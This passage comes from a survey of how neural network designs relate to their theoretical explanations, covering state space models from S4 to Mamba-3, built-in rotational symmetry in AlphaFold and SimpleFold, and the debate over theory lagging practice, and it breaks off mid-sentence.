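Removing the tanh from the recurrence raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pixels from 69.9% to 72.2%. Switching to a diagonal matrix of complex numbers raised it to 86.5%. Each number was then written as a size and an angle, with a formula that keeps the size below 1, and the starting sizes were drawn from a narrow band close to 1. These changes raised accuracy to 88.1%, and the network could now solve the shorter version of the path task.

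The last change, a rescaling of the input, came from a calculation like those behind initialization rules. If each step multiplies the state by $\lambda$ and the inputs are random, the state's mean square grows by a factor of $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$, which is about 50 for $\lambda = 0.99$. Multiplying the input by $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$ cancels this growth. With that correction and small starting angles, the network scored 94.2% on Path-X. Its average over the six tasks was 86.3%, compared with 86.5% in S4's published results.

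Orvieto and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the starting eigenvalues matters, not the particular formula. Their experiments support this well for the Long Range Arena, where the HiPPO derivation contributed a set of memories that fade slowly without exploding. A much shorter argument gives the same thing, but nobody had it in a working form in 2021. Other groups still found HiPPO a convenient place to start. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, used S4's theory to initialize a simpler layer and reached 87.4% on the same benchmark.

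### A prior that data can replace

Another weakness of the Long Range Arena results was that researchers trained every model from random weights, although in practice people nearly always pretrain Transformers. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) added a pretraining stage that used only each task's own training sequences. The model first learned to predict hidden or upcoming parts of these sequences, and then learned to classify them.

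| Model | From scratch | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original settings | 53.7% | 81.8% |
| Larger Transformer with rotary positions | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

With pretraining, the 12-point gap between the larger Transformer and S4 shrank to about half a point. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains, which remained when pretraining and training from scratch had the same compute budget. Pretraining also made the derived parts of state space models less important. On four of the tasks, a bare diagonal model scored 77% against S4's 83% when trained from scratch, and 83.4% against 84.5% after pretraining.

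Amos and colleagues also looked at the memories that pretrained S4 models had learned. HiPPO prescribes one rate of fading for all data, but the learned rates differed between tasks and layers, and on text the memories were shorter than HiPPO's. On Path-X, the weights peaked at multiples of 128 steps, the width of the picture, so the network had learned which pixels lie above one another.

The derived matrix thus provided information that data can also provide, and it is still useful where the data don't provide enough. On raw speech, pretrained Transformers reached 91.5% and S4 reached 96.5%. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 steps, S4 scored 87%, while the Transformer required too many computing resources to run.

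### Mamba

S4 was weaker at language. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, traced this to the fixed rule that had made the convolution possible. If $A$, $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ are the same at every step, the model can't selectively remember a name and ignore a filler word. They illustrated this with a task that requires reproducing a few marked tokens scattered at random among blanks. A plain S4 network got 18.3% right, and computing $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the current token raised accuracy to 97.0%.

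The change gave up the convolution, so Gu and Dao wrote an algorithm that computes the recurrence in parallel and keeps the large state in the chip's fastest memory. In the simplest case, with one number $h$ as the state, the new rule is

$$h_k = (1-g_k)\,h_{k-1} + g_k u_k$$

where $g_k$ is the sigmoid of a learned function of the input. If that function gives 3, $g_k$ is 0.95 and the new input replaces nearly the whole state. If it gives −3, the state keeps 95% of its old value. This is the recurrent gate that the HiPPO paper had recovered as its one-coefficient case. Gu and Dao call the step from continuous to discrete time the "principled foundation of heuristic gating mechanisms." The heuristic came first by more than two decades, however, and the derivation does not say that $\Delta$ should depend on the input. The copying task suggested that.

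Mamba initializes the diagonal of $A$ to −1, −2, −3 and so on, the real-valued choice that had done badly on pictures and speech a year earlier. "How to Train Your HiPPO" contains a proof that no model with this diagonal matrix computes a best-fit summary of the kind HiPPO defines. Mamba therefore kept HiPPO's eigenvalues without its guarantee. Gu and Dao did not consider these particular values very important, writing that they "expect many initializations to work fine," and random real values also worked well in their language tests. They suspect that complex numbers help with continuous signals such as sound but not with text.

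Mamba matched a strong Transformer recipe at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters. A 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on a group of language tests, while Pythia-6.9B, an older Transformer more than twice its size and trained on the same data, averaged 61.7%.

### From one decay rate to rotations

Mamba-2 (2024) simplified the design further by replacing the remaining list of eigenvalues with a single fading rate for each head. *TIDES* (2026) attributes the change to hardware, since a single rate allows faster matrix multiplication and a larger state.

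*Mamba-3* (2026) restored some of the older mathematics. Its state transitions are complex-valued again, and *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) describes their effect. In Mamba-2, a transition can shrink the part of the state that a head carries forward but can't change its direction. In Mamba-3, it can also rotate pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the input. Rotation can track whether the number of 1s in the input so far is odd or even, which shrinking alone can't do, because a pair can make a half turn at every 1 and stay still at every 0.

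The angles in S4 came from a theory of how to summarize the past, whereas those in Mamba-3 let the model compute more functions. Mamba-3 also converts from continuous to discrete time more accurately. The choice of conversion made no noticeable difference in the 2022 tests of diagonal models, but those tests did not include Mamba-3's formula, and they used models whose update rule did not depend on the input. Mamba-3's developers report that it models language better than earlier state space models with the same amount of computation, both alone and in hybrids that alternate with attention layers.

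Most released language models that use these layers are hybrids. AI21's Jamba, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0 all combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers. The informal argument for hybrids is that a fixed-size state must discard some information, while attention can look up any earlier token exactly. Developers found the ratio of Mamba to attention layers by trying different ones.

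### Deriving the update from a memory objective

Some recent designs return to HiPPO's method with a different objective. They treat the state as a matrix $S$ that should return a value $v$ when multiplied by its key $k$. The error for the current token is $\tfrac12\|Sk - v\|^2$, and one step of gradient descent on it gives

$$S \leftarrow S - \beta\,(Sk - v)\,k^T$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. This is the rule in DeltaNet, the model from which ASI-Arch began its search. Suppose the memory holds 3 under some key of length 1, and a new token stores 5 under the same key. Basic linear attention only adds, so the memory would then return 8. With $\beta = 1$, the rule above replaces the 3 and returns 5.

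Here the derivation still determines the update, but the network learns the keys, the values and $\beta$, and therefore what to store. Forgetting also doesn't follow from the objective. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba combined with attention in Qwen3-Next, adds a fading rate like Mamba-2's. A penalty on the size of $S$ would produce this fading, but the recall problem doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be.

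If the objective is right, minimizing it better should produce better language models. MesaNet, which Johannes von Oswald and colleagues presented in 2025, tests this. At every token, it finds the best $S$ for all the pairs so far instead of taking one gradient step. It predicted text better than earlier recurrent models, especially in long contexts, but it also used more computation per token. Giving a one-step model the same extra computation in another form, such as a larger state, would show how much of the improvement comes from the objective.

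## Built-in symmetry in protein structure prediction

The designer of a state space model has to choose an objective for its memory, and different objectives lead to different update rules. Physical symmetry gives the designer less choice. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry, so the designer of a network for studying molecules knows something about the right answers before seeing any data. Mathematicians have worked out in detail how to build such knowledge into a network. It is less clear whether doing so is worthwhile, and two successive versions of AlphaFold, the best-known protein model, took opposite approaches.

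### From a rotated molecule to a convolution

Suppose a network receives the positions of a molecule's atoms and predicts the force on each one. For one atom it predicts (2, 0, 0), a force along the x axis. If someone turns the whole molecule by 90 degrees about the z axis, the correct force turns with it and becomes (0, 2, 0). A network that gets this right for every molecule and every rotation is equivariant to rotation. For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a transformation $g$, the condition is

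$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

If the network predicts the molecule's energy instead, the output should not change at all. This special case is called invariance.

An ordinary network might predict (0.1, 1.8, 0.2) for the turned molecule, because nothing in its design connects the two inputs. One remedy is data augmentation, training the network on randomly turned copies of each example until it has approximately learned the rule. The other is to restrict the layers so that no setting of the weights can break the rule.

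Convolution is the simplest example of such a restriction. Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs arranged in a ring, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$. In general, it has 16 independent weights. Now require that shifting the inputs by one place around the ring shifts the outputs by one place. The weight from input 1 to output 1 must then equal the weight from input 2 to output 2, and in general $W_{i+1,\,j+1} = W_{ij}$. The table of weights becomes

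$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & c & d\\ d & a & b & c\\ c & d & a & b\\ b & c & d & a\end{pmatrix}$$

The symmetry alone reduces the number of independent weights to four, and every output applies the same four to the inputs around it, which makes the operation a convolution.

For a gray picture of 32 by 32 pixels, an unrestricted layer of this kind has about a million weights, and shift symmetry cuts them to 1,024. Filters in image classifiers are often only 3 by 3, which leaves nine weights. This further reduction comes from an assumption separate from shift symmetry, that a pixel's neighbors matter most.

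*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended the idea to other symmetries. To handle quarter turns, for example, a layer can apply each filter in four orientations with the same weights. Turning the picture then turns the four resulting maps and changes their order, which preserves information about the rotation for the next layer. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews a 2018 theorem by Risi Kondor and Shubhendu Trivedi, which states that a network is equivariant to a group of transformations if and only if it has a convolutional structure. Even here, the general theory came after the practice, as researchers had used convolution on images since the 1980s. The theorem covers networks built from linear layers and activation functions, so attention needs a separate construction.

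### Invariant point attention

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for over 50 years when AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a 2020 blind test on structures that were not yet public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

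*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two stages. The first, the trunk, compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, because amino acids that change together over evolution are often close together in the folded shape. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The second stage, the structure module, places each amino acid in space as a small rigid body with its own position $t_i$ and orientation $R_i$.

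The structure module uses invariant point attention. Each amino acid produces a query point and a key point, described relative to its own position and orientation. The module converts both to common coordinates and measures the squared distance between them:

$$\big\| (R_i q_i + t_i) - (R_j k_j + t_j) \big\|^2$$

The larger the distance, the smaller the attention weight from amino acid $i$ to amino acid $j$. If the whole protein rotates, the difference between the two points rotates too, but its length stays the same. The weights also depend on ordinary dot products and the table of pairs, neither of which depends on the protein's orientation, so the rotation leaves the weights unchanged. The information passed between amino acids also consists partly of points, which the module converts back to the receiving amino acid's own coordinates, so the rotation cancels there.

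Jumper and colleagues did not enforce every geometric constraint they knew. Neighboring amino acids are joined by a bond with a nearly fixed geometry, but the structure module lets them move apart because the overall shape is easier to correct when every piece can move freely. Distances among three points must obey the triangle inequality, so the trunk passes information among the three pairs in each triangle, but it does not force the distances to be consistent.

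### What happened without it

AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy when Jumper and colleagues trained a version without invariant point attention, which calculated positions directly from the trunk's description of each amino acid. Many people had expected the equivariant attention to be central to AlphaFold 2's success. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on protein structure prediction and reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication, called the small size of the loss "shocking" in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021).

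Accuracy did fall considerably when the designers also removed recycling, which feeds the predicted structure back through the whole network up to three more times. AlQuraishi therefore considered invariant point attention an efficient refinement method that recycling could replace. He added that removing recycling alone also did little harm, although a reader of his post objected that one accuracy measure had dropped a lot.

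The small effect is less surprising because the ablation removed the symmetry from the attention layers but not from the training objective. An amino acid sequence has no orientation, so a folding network may output the protein in any orientation. AlphaFold 2's loss, which the version without invariant point attention kept, allows for this by aligning the predicted and true structures on each amino acid in turn before measuring the errors, so the orientation of the whole protein does not affect the result.

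### Raw coordinates in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and ions. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. During training, the diffusion model receives atom coordinates with random noise added and has to predict the true coordinates. Strong noise makes it learn the overall shape, and weak noise makes it learn the details of chemical bonds. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps.

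The diffusion model works on raw coordinates "without rotational frames or any equivariant processing." It learns to handle any orientation from random rotations and shifts of the coordinates. Abramson and colleagues dropped the mathematically elegant frames and equivariant processing for two reasons. An ablation of AlphaFold 2 had shown that removing most of the structure module's complexity had only a modest effect, and the rigid bodies designed for amino acids were awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules.

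AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the preceding AlphaFold model for single proteins and for pairs of proteins. High accuracy therefore doesn't require equivariant layers, but removing them may not have caused the improvement, because the trunk, the training data and the objective also changed. The diffusion model also had a new fault. It predicted compact structure in parts of proteins that have none. To correct this, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from the older model to the training data, so AlphaFold 3 learned partly from a network with the symmetry built in.

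### General-purpose blocks

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), developed at Apple, went further by leaving out the table of pairs, the triangle operations and the search for related proteins. Its models consist of standard Transformer blocks, with SwiGLU layers and rotary position embeddings like those in language models, and they learn rotational symmetry from randomly rotated structures. The largest of the six has 3 billion parameters.

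The table gives average TM-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the overall shapes match. CAMEO22 has 183 proteins, and the CASP14 subset has 70 harder ones. ESMFold combines a language model trained on protein sequences with a specialized folding network. ESMFlow is a version of ESMFold retrained to generate structures from noise, as SimpleFold does.

| Model | Searches for related proteins | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
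|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ESMFlow | No | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

AlphaFold 2 is clearly better than SimpleFold on the harder proteins, but it also uses evolutionary information that SimpleFold lacks, so the gap doesn't measure the value of symmetry. ESMFold is a closer comparison because, like SimpleFold, it takes its description of the sequence from a protein language model. SimpleFold scored slightly higher than ESMFold on one test and slightly lower on the other.

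The training data complicate the comparison. Of the roughly 9 million structures used to train the largest model, only about 160,000 came from experiments. The rest were predictions, mainly by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Yuyang Wang and colleagues showed that a general-purpose network can reproduce much of what specialized networks have learned when it is trained on millions of their predictions. Their result does not settle whether it could have learned as much from the experimental structures alone, which were nearly all that existed in 2021. SimpleFold's loss also includes a term that compares distances between atoms, which do not depend on the protein's orientation.

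### How attention can measure distance

A Transformer without built-in symmetry still has to work out which atoms are close together. BLOPIG's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a post on the blog of an Oxford protein research group, explains why this is hard. With the sine and cosine encodings of the original Transformer, the dot product for two positions behaves like the cosine of the difference between them. In three dimensions, one can add a cosine for each coordinate:

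$$\cos\Delta x + \cos\Delta y + \cos\Delta z \approx 3 - \tfrac12\big(\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2+\Delta z^2\big)$$

The right-hand side depends only on distance, but the approximation holds only when the differences are small. For two atoms 0.5 units apart, the sum is 2.878 if they lie along one axis and 2.876 if they lie along the diagonal, so direction hardly matters. At a distance of 2 units, the sums are 1.58 and 1.21, so the network would treat equally distant atoms differently depending on direction.

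Learned symmetry is thus likely to be good over short distances and poorer over long ones, unless the network combines several scales. BLOPIG guesses that general-purpose Transformers can learn a protein's coarse shape but that fine details will probably still need specialized designs. SimpleFold gives mixed evidence. On a measure of local accuracy that includes every atom, its largest model scored 0.773 to ESMFold's 0.792 on CAMEO22, but 0.666 to ESMFold's 0.637 on CASP14.

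### The same task at the same budget

The protein models differ from one another in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of equivariance. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary Transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, and kept the two otherwise as similar as they could. Their team included Taco Cohen, who had helped introduce group equivariant networks in 2016. Both models predicted the motion of 3 to 10 solid objects that fall and collide in a simulator.

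In one series of experiments, the researchers varied the amount of training data while keeping computation fixed. The equivariant model did better at every dataset size, and its advantage over the ordinary model grew as the data became scarcer. Data augmentation removed the ordinary model's disadvantage on small datasets, where training repeated each example thousands of times, in a new orientation each time. This supports the usual view that augmentation can substitute for built-in symmetry.

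When the data were practically unlimited and the model saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference. The usual view implies that equivariance shouldn't help here either, but the equivariant model still had about half the loss. It kept this advantage at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. For a budget of $C$ operations, the fitted curves for the best achievable loss were

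$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

By the first formula, the ordinary model would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The ratio between the two losses falls from about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would meet at around $10^{27}$ operations. But the uncertainty in the exponents is larger than the difference between them, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage would disappear.

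Comparing models by operation count also favors the equivariant model. Its layers consist of many small calculations that graphics chips handle inefficiently, and Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a 13-fold reduction in operations. They expect better software to narrow this difference, but anyone choosing a model now has to consider its current training time.

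The symmetry itself also may not have produced the advantage. The equivariant model represents positions, directions and rotations with sets of 16 numbers, which Brehmer and colleagues suggest make free fall very easy to express. Testing an ordinary Transformer with the same geometric operations but no enforced symmetry would show how much those operations contribute. Both models in the study also moved each object as a rigid whole, a constraint that improved results substantially in early tests.

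### Forces in molecules and materials

Researchers also use neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, which lets them simulate molecules and materials far faster than quantum-mechanical calculations allow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) recounts that NequIP, an early equivariant model, greatly reduced the training data needed. Yet it names as the state of the art EScAIP, which does not strictly enforce rotational symmetry. The two models differ in many other ways, so this shows only that a leading model does not need the constraint.

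*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared how different architectures improve with size on this task and found that equivariant networks gained more from scale than ordinary ones, whereas their advantage stayed roughly constant for colliding objects. The finding contradicts the common expectation that large networks can simply learn the symmetry.

Differences between the tasks may partly explain why the results for force models and protein folding disagree. A force model must return forces that match the orientation of the atoms it receives. In a simulation, each prediction affects all the later ones, so errors that depend on the molecule's orientation can build up. A folding model starts from a sequence and only has to get the protein's shape right, in any orientation.

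For any of these tasks, an equivariant network is mathematically guaranteed to preserve its symmetry exactly, whatever its weights and however unfamiliar the molecule. This is useful only if the designer has chosen the right symmetry. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from one of two mirror-image forms of amino acids, so a folding network that treated reflections like rotations could not distinguish a protein from its mirror image, and training could not correct the mistake.

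The equation $f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$ guarantees symmetry, but it doesn't determine whether building that symmetry into a model is a good use of a computing budget. In the colliding-objects study, the equivariant model performed about 61 operations per parameter for each token, while the ordinary model performed 6.

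## Why explanations usually follow the design, and whether that will change

Symmetry is unusual because it lets mathematicians derive part of a network's structure, and even then only experiments could show whether the benefits of that structure outweighed its drawbacks. People adopted most components because they worked, and explained them afterwards, sometimes wrongly. Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations usually come later. Some of these may disappear, but others probably won't.

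### Cheap trials

Trying a design usually takes less work than analyzing it. Shazeer ranked the gated feed-forward layers by experiment in 2020, while the kernel theory of gating came six years later and still doesn't rank them. Nguyen adds that AI developers optimize the same number that measures progress, so they can keep whatever raises it. Medicine can't work like this, for ethical and practical reasons. Scale has further weakened the motive for analysis, because a larger model trained on more data tends to perform better whether or not anyone understands it.

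If explanations usually follow the design because trials are cheap, calculation should come first where trials are expensive, and to some extent it does. muP spread because nobody can afford to try dozens of learning rates on the largest models. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs that predict the loss of larger ones, have a similar use. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that AI labs use scaling laws to plan training runs and treat a departure from the prediction as a sign of trouble.

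But if trying a design takes few resources, testing an explanation should too. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a network, which is more access than most sciences have to what they study. The noise experiment that refuted the first account of batch normalization needed only an ordinary image classifier and a small dataset, yet it came three years after the method. The ease of running trials explains why designs appear first, but not why the reasons given for them go untested for so long.

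### The missing description of data

A theorist would need to know the architecture, the loss, the learning rule and the data to calculate in advance which network will perform best. Designers specify the first three exactly, but nobody has a comparable description of natural data. Known regularities, such as Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, are far from enough to derive the best architecture for a body of text. In ArchitectureIQ, changing the dataset could change which recipe performed best, and language models rarely identified the change.

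Theorists often fill the gap by assuming Gaussian inputs. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) shows that this can be misleading. It examines whether a mixture of experts, which uses only a few of its neurons for each token, can imitate the ordinary feed-forward layer of a trained language model. Suppose the input has $d$ entries, one equal to 1 and the rest 0, and the layer only has to copy it. A mixture of $d$ single-neuron experts can do this by running only the expert that matches the nonzero entry, while an ordinary layer needs all $d$ neurons. This saving disappears for Gaussian inputs. Boix-Adsera proved that a mixture with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons then can't copy the input even approximately, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is exponentially large.

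The inputs inside real language models are closer to the first case, since each is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Boix-Adsera trained small substitutes to imitate the middle feed-forward layer of three models with 70 to 410 million parameters. On the layer's real inputs, a mixture of experts sometimes matched an ordinary substitute while using an eighth as many active neurons. On Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, the mixtures had almost no advantage. So a theorist who assumed Gaussian data would have advised against mixtures of experts, which several major labs had already adopted.

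Some predictions are still possible without a theory of data. Initialization rules and muP use almost no information about the data, and scaling laws extrapolate the loss without describing the text, although nobody can reliably calculate their exponents beforehand. The no-free-lunch theorem states that no learning method beats another when averaged over all conceivable tasks, which implies that a method's success depends on the data. But Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, object to using the theorem to excuse methods without guarantees, because it does not rule out methods that have them.

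### Rival designs that perform alike

Results also do little to narrow down explanations when very different designs perform equally well. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens. It matched the performance of residual convolutional networks with two to four times less computation. Attention was a natural explanation, because it connects distant parts of a picture in one step, whereas a convolution combines only neighboring pixels.

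Later work removed much of the difference between convolutional networks and Transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) noted that the two differed in training methods as well as structure. It changed a convolutional network step by step toward a Transformer's overall design, using only standard convolutional parts, and the result competed well with Transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained convolutional networks on a very large collection of labeled images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. Their best network classified 90.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the series matched the reported performance of vision Transformers trained with comparable amounts of computation. They did not retrain the Transformers for the comparison, so a small difference in either direction could remain.

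A theory of why attention beats convolution on images would thus have explained a gap that came largely from the training recipe. The same mistake is possible with language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 64 models trained from scratch to test one architectural change, with the baselines tuned as carefully as the new design. An ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points above a Transformer baseline that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget. A new architecture compared with Nvidia's baseline could have appeared to gain 2.5 points even if the architecture itself contributed nothing. Lipton and Steinhardt cite an older case in which better tuning put the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, back at the top of a leaderboard, above a series of more complicated successors.

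Simon and colleagues see the similarity between designs as good news. If many architectures reach the same result, the explanation should depend only on what they have in common, which may make it simpler. Their most striking example is that a Transformer and a convolutional network generate nearly identical images when they start from the same noise. Such similarity leaves less to explain about why one part is better than another, and more about what gradient descent does with any reasonable network. Engineers still have reason to choose between equally accurate designs, because they can differ in speed and memory use.

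### Effects that change with size

An explanation can also hold for small models but fail for the larger ones that people want to build. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* tested hybrids that process the image with a convolutional network before passing the result to a Transformer. The hybrids slightly outperformed pure Transformers when trained with little compute, but the advantage vanished in larger models.

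*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) found a larger change in language models with 60,000 parameters. After training on 16 million bytes of text, the worst Transformer shape (its combination of depth, width and related settings) had a loss 22.6% higher than the best. Replacing the best Transformer with a gated state space model lowered the loss by only 4.6%. After 130 million bytes, the ranking of the shapes had reversed, and deeper networks did better. The longer runs also had more training steps and a different schedule, so the extra text may not be the whole cause. Either way, a researcher working at this size could have made a new architecture look much better by comparing it with a poorly shaped baseline.

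An effect that changes with network size can also help test an explanation, as it did when a learned convolution on the residual path harmed only the deeper networks. Simon and colleagues suggest that such changes should eventually level off. Under their Discretization Hypothesis, a finite network approximates an infinitely large one, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth surface. Finite size would then save computation, but any improvement in performance it brought could also be achieved by other means. They add that a single general benefit that only finite size could provide would refute the hypothesis.

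### The reward for giving a reason

Lipton and Steinhardt partly blame the way researchers publish. Reviewers favor technical novelty and depth, so a paper that reports a working trick is more likely to be accepted if it also contains a theory. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to add equations to a paper because they convince reviewers. The paper that introduced Adam included a convergence theorem for convex problems, but training the networks people use Adam for is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was incorrect, but this had little effect on Adam's popularity.

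Lipton and Steinhardt's main example of speculation presented as explanation is batch normalization. The original paper never specified how to measure internal covariate shift, so its explanation was too vague to be clearly true or false. A later paper nevertheless described the shift as a well-known cause of difficulty in training. By contrast, the paper that introduced dropout speculated at length about a parallel with sexual reproduction, but kept this in a section labeled "Motivation," which made clear that it was not a result. Lipton and Steinhardt also list examples of these faults from their own papers, and they label their account of what causes the faults as speculation.

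These incentives explain why weak reasons get published, but not why nobody had a better reason before the experiment. A design can also succeed without any explanation, as SwiGLU did. Stricter standards might slow the field down. Several people who read drafts of Lipton and Steinhardt's critique compared research to stochastic gradient descent, in which many quick, noisy steps usually get further than a few exact ones. The 2012 network that began the rise of deep learning in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for the ablations might not have been worth it there, since the experiments took so much computation and the results were so strong. They reply that the extra work often takes only a few days.

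### The alchemy dispute

The best-known argument about this took place in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi, accepting an award for an older paper written with Benjamin Recht, said that machine learning had become alchemy. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had meant the word as a description of a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. They asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems," and considered better experiments more important than more mathematics.

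They also argued that components are hard to explain one at a time, because practitioners adjust an architecture until the usual optimizers can train it. A new optimizer can then lower the training error faster but produce a model that does worse on new data, because people selected the architecture to suit the old optimizer. A good result may therefore be due to the combination of architecture and optimizer.

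In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of convolutional networks, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that, historically, inventions have almost always come before the theory of how they work. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the airplane preceded aerodynamics. He thought this happens because theorists naturally study simple things and turn to a complicated one only when it has become useful. He also thought the demand for theory was dangerous, because researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years for lack of a guarantee of convergence, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. He compared favoring methods with such guarantees to looking for car keys under a streetlight after losing them somewhere else.

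In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded, "Math for math's sake won't help," and agreed that alchemical approaches speed the field up. His concern was teaching. Someone who has run thousands of experiments develops an intuition for what works, but a newcomer sees only entire models that somehow succeed, with no small, reliable facts to learn from. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just recover the keys, does well to start where the light is good.

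LeCun mostly responded as if Rahimi and Recht had demanded proofs, which they had not. The later history of batch normalization supports their actual request, because a simple experiment with added noise did more than any theorem to discredit the original explanation. But LeCun's warning also holds, since language models would have gone without gated feed-forward layers for six years if designers had refused to use them until someone could explain them.

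### Steam engines and airplanes

Simon and colleagues use the same two inventions as LeCun, but as grounds for expecting a theory of deep learning. Both inventions did come before their theories, but the comparison leaves out a stage in between. According to Biderman and colleagues, early aircraft designers adjusted wings and control surfaces by trial and error, the Wright brothers then measured lift and drag systematically in a wind tunnel and compiled tables of the results, and a full theory followed later. Those tables are close to what Rahimi wanted from deep learning, so the history of the airplane supports his position at least as well as LeCun's.

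LeCun's list of inventions is also selective, since it includes only technologies that a theory eventually explained. For other technologies, the theory came first. James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied that radio waves exist about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Nguyen cites spaceflight and semiconductors, and treats theory before technology as the norm and AI as the exception. LeCun and Nguyen draw opposite conclusions from a handful of examples each, and neither list can establish what usually happens.

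The steam engine is most useful as a standard for what a theory ought to provide. The work that Sadi Carnot began in 1824 led to a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, this is 1 − 293/373, or 21%, however ingenious the engine. With steam at 500 °C it is 62%. An engineer learns from the formula which quantity to change and how much improvement is still possible. Deep learning has no comparable limit for architectures. muP is more like a rule for building the same engine at a larger size.

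Steam also behaves the same way in every engine, whereas a network's behavior depends on its data. The engines changed little while physicists studied them, but Nguyen observes that AI research keeps producing the objects it has to explain, so what theorists study keeps changing.

### Performance before understanding

Nguyen distinguishes three forms of rigor: clear concepts, scientific understanding and reliable performance. Reliability in aeronautics comes from well-understood theory, whereas deep learning relies on extensive testing instead. Researchers often can't tell where to look for an explanation, because a network's behavior might come from single neurons, interactions between layers, the course of training or the data. Networks also learn features that people can't readily interpret. Nguyen argues that complexity alone doesn't account for this problem, since brains and large collections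 of molecules are complex too. Several explanations tend to fit the same behavior, and researchers propose many of them only after seeing it. Nguyen also accepts that some networks may have no description short enough for a person to grasp.

Nguyen does not think the imbalance is permanent, because it was different in earlier kinds of AI. Symbolic programs followed explicit rules that anyone could trace, and the statistical methods that came later had mathematical guarantees. These examples show that people can build AI they understand, but they are weak evidence that such AI will return, since both approaches lost ground to deep learning, which worked better even though people understood it less.

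### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic, though they concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They expect a "learning mechanics," a mathematical theory that predicts average quantities such as the loss, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. They offer five lines of evidence for this view.

| Evidence | Example | Still open |
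|---|---|---|
| Cases that people can solve exactly | Networks without activation functions learn the strongest patterns in the data first | A general solution for nonlinear networks |
| Informative limits | Very wide networks either keep their initial features or learn new ones, depending on how the output is scaled | Which limit of infinite depth matters |
| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation | Calculating the exponents in advance |
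| Theories of hyperparameters | muP | How fast the best settings stabilize with width |
| Universal behavior | Different networks form similar internal representations | How to measure similarity |

One of their empirical laws shows how such a theory can develop. Suppose that the loss along some direction is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent changes $\theta$ to

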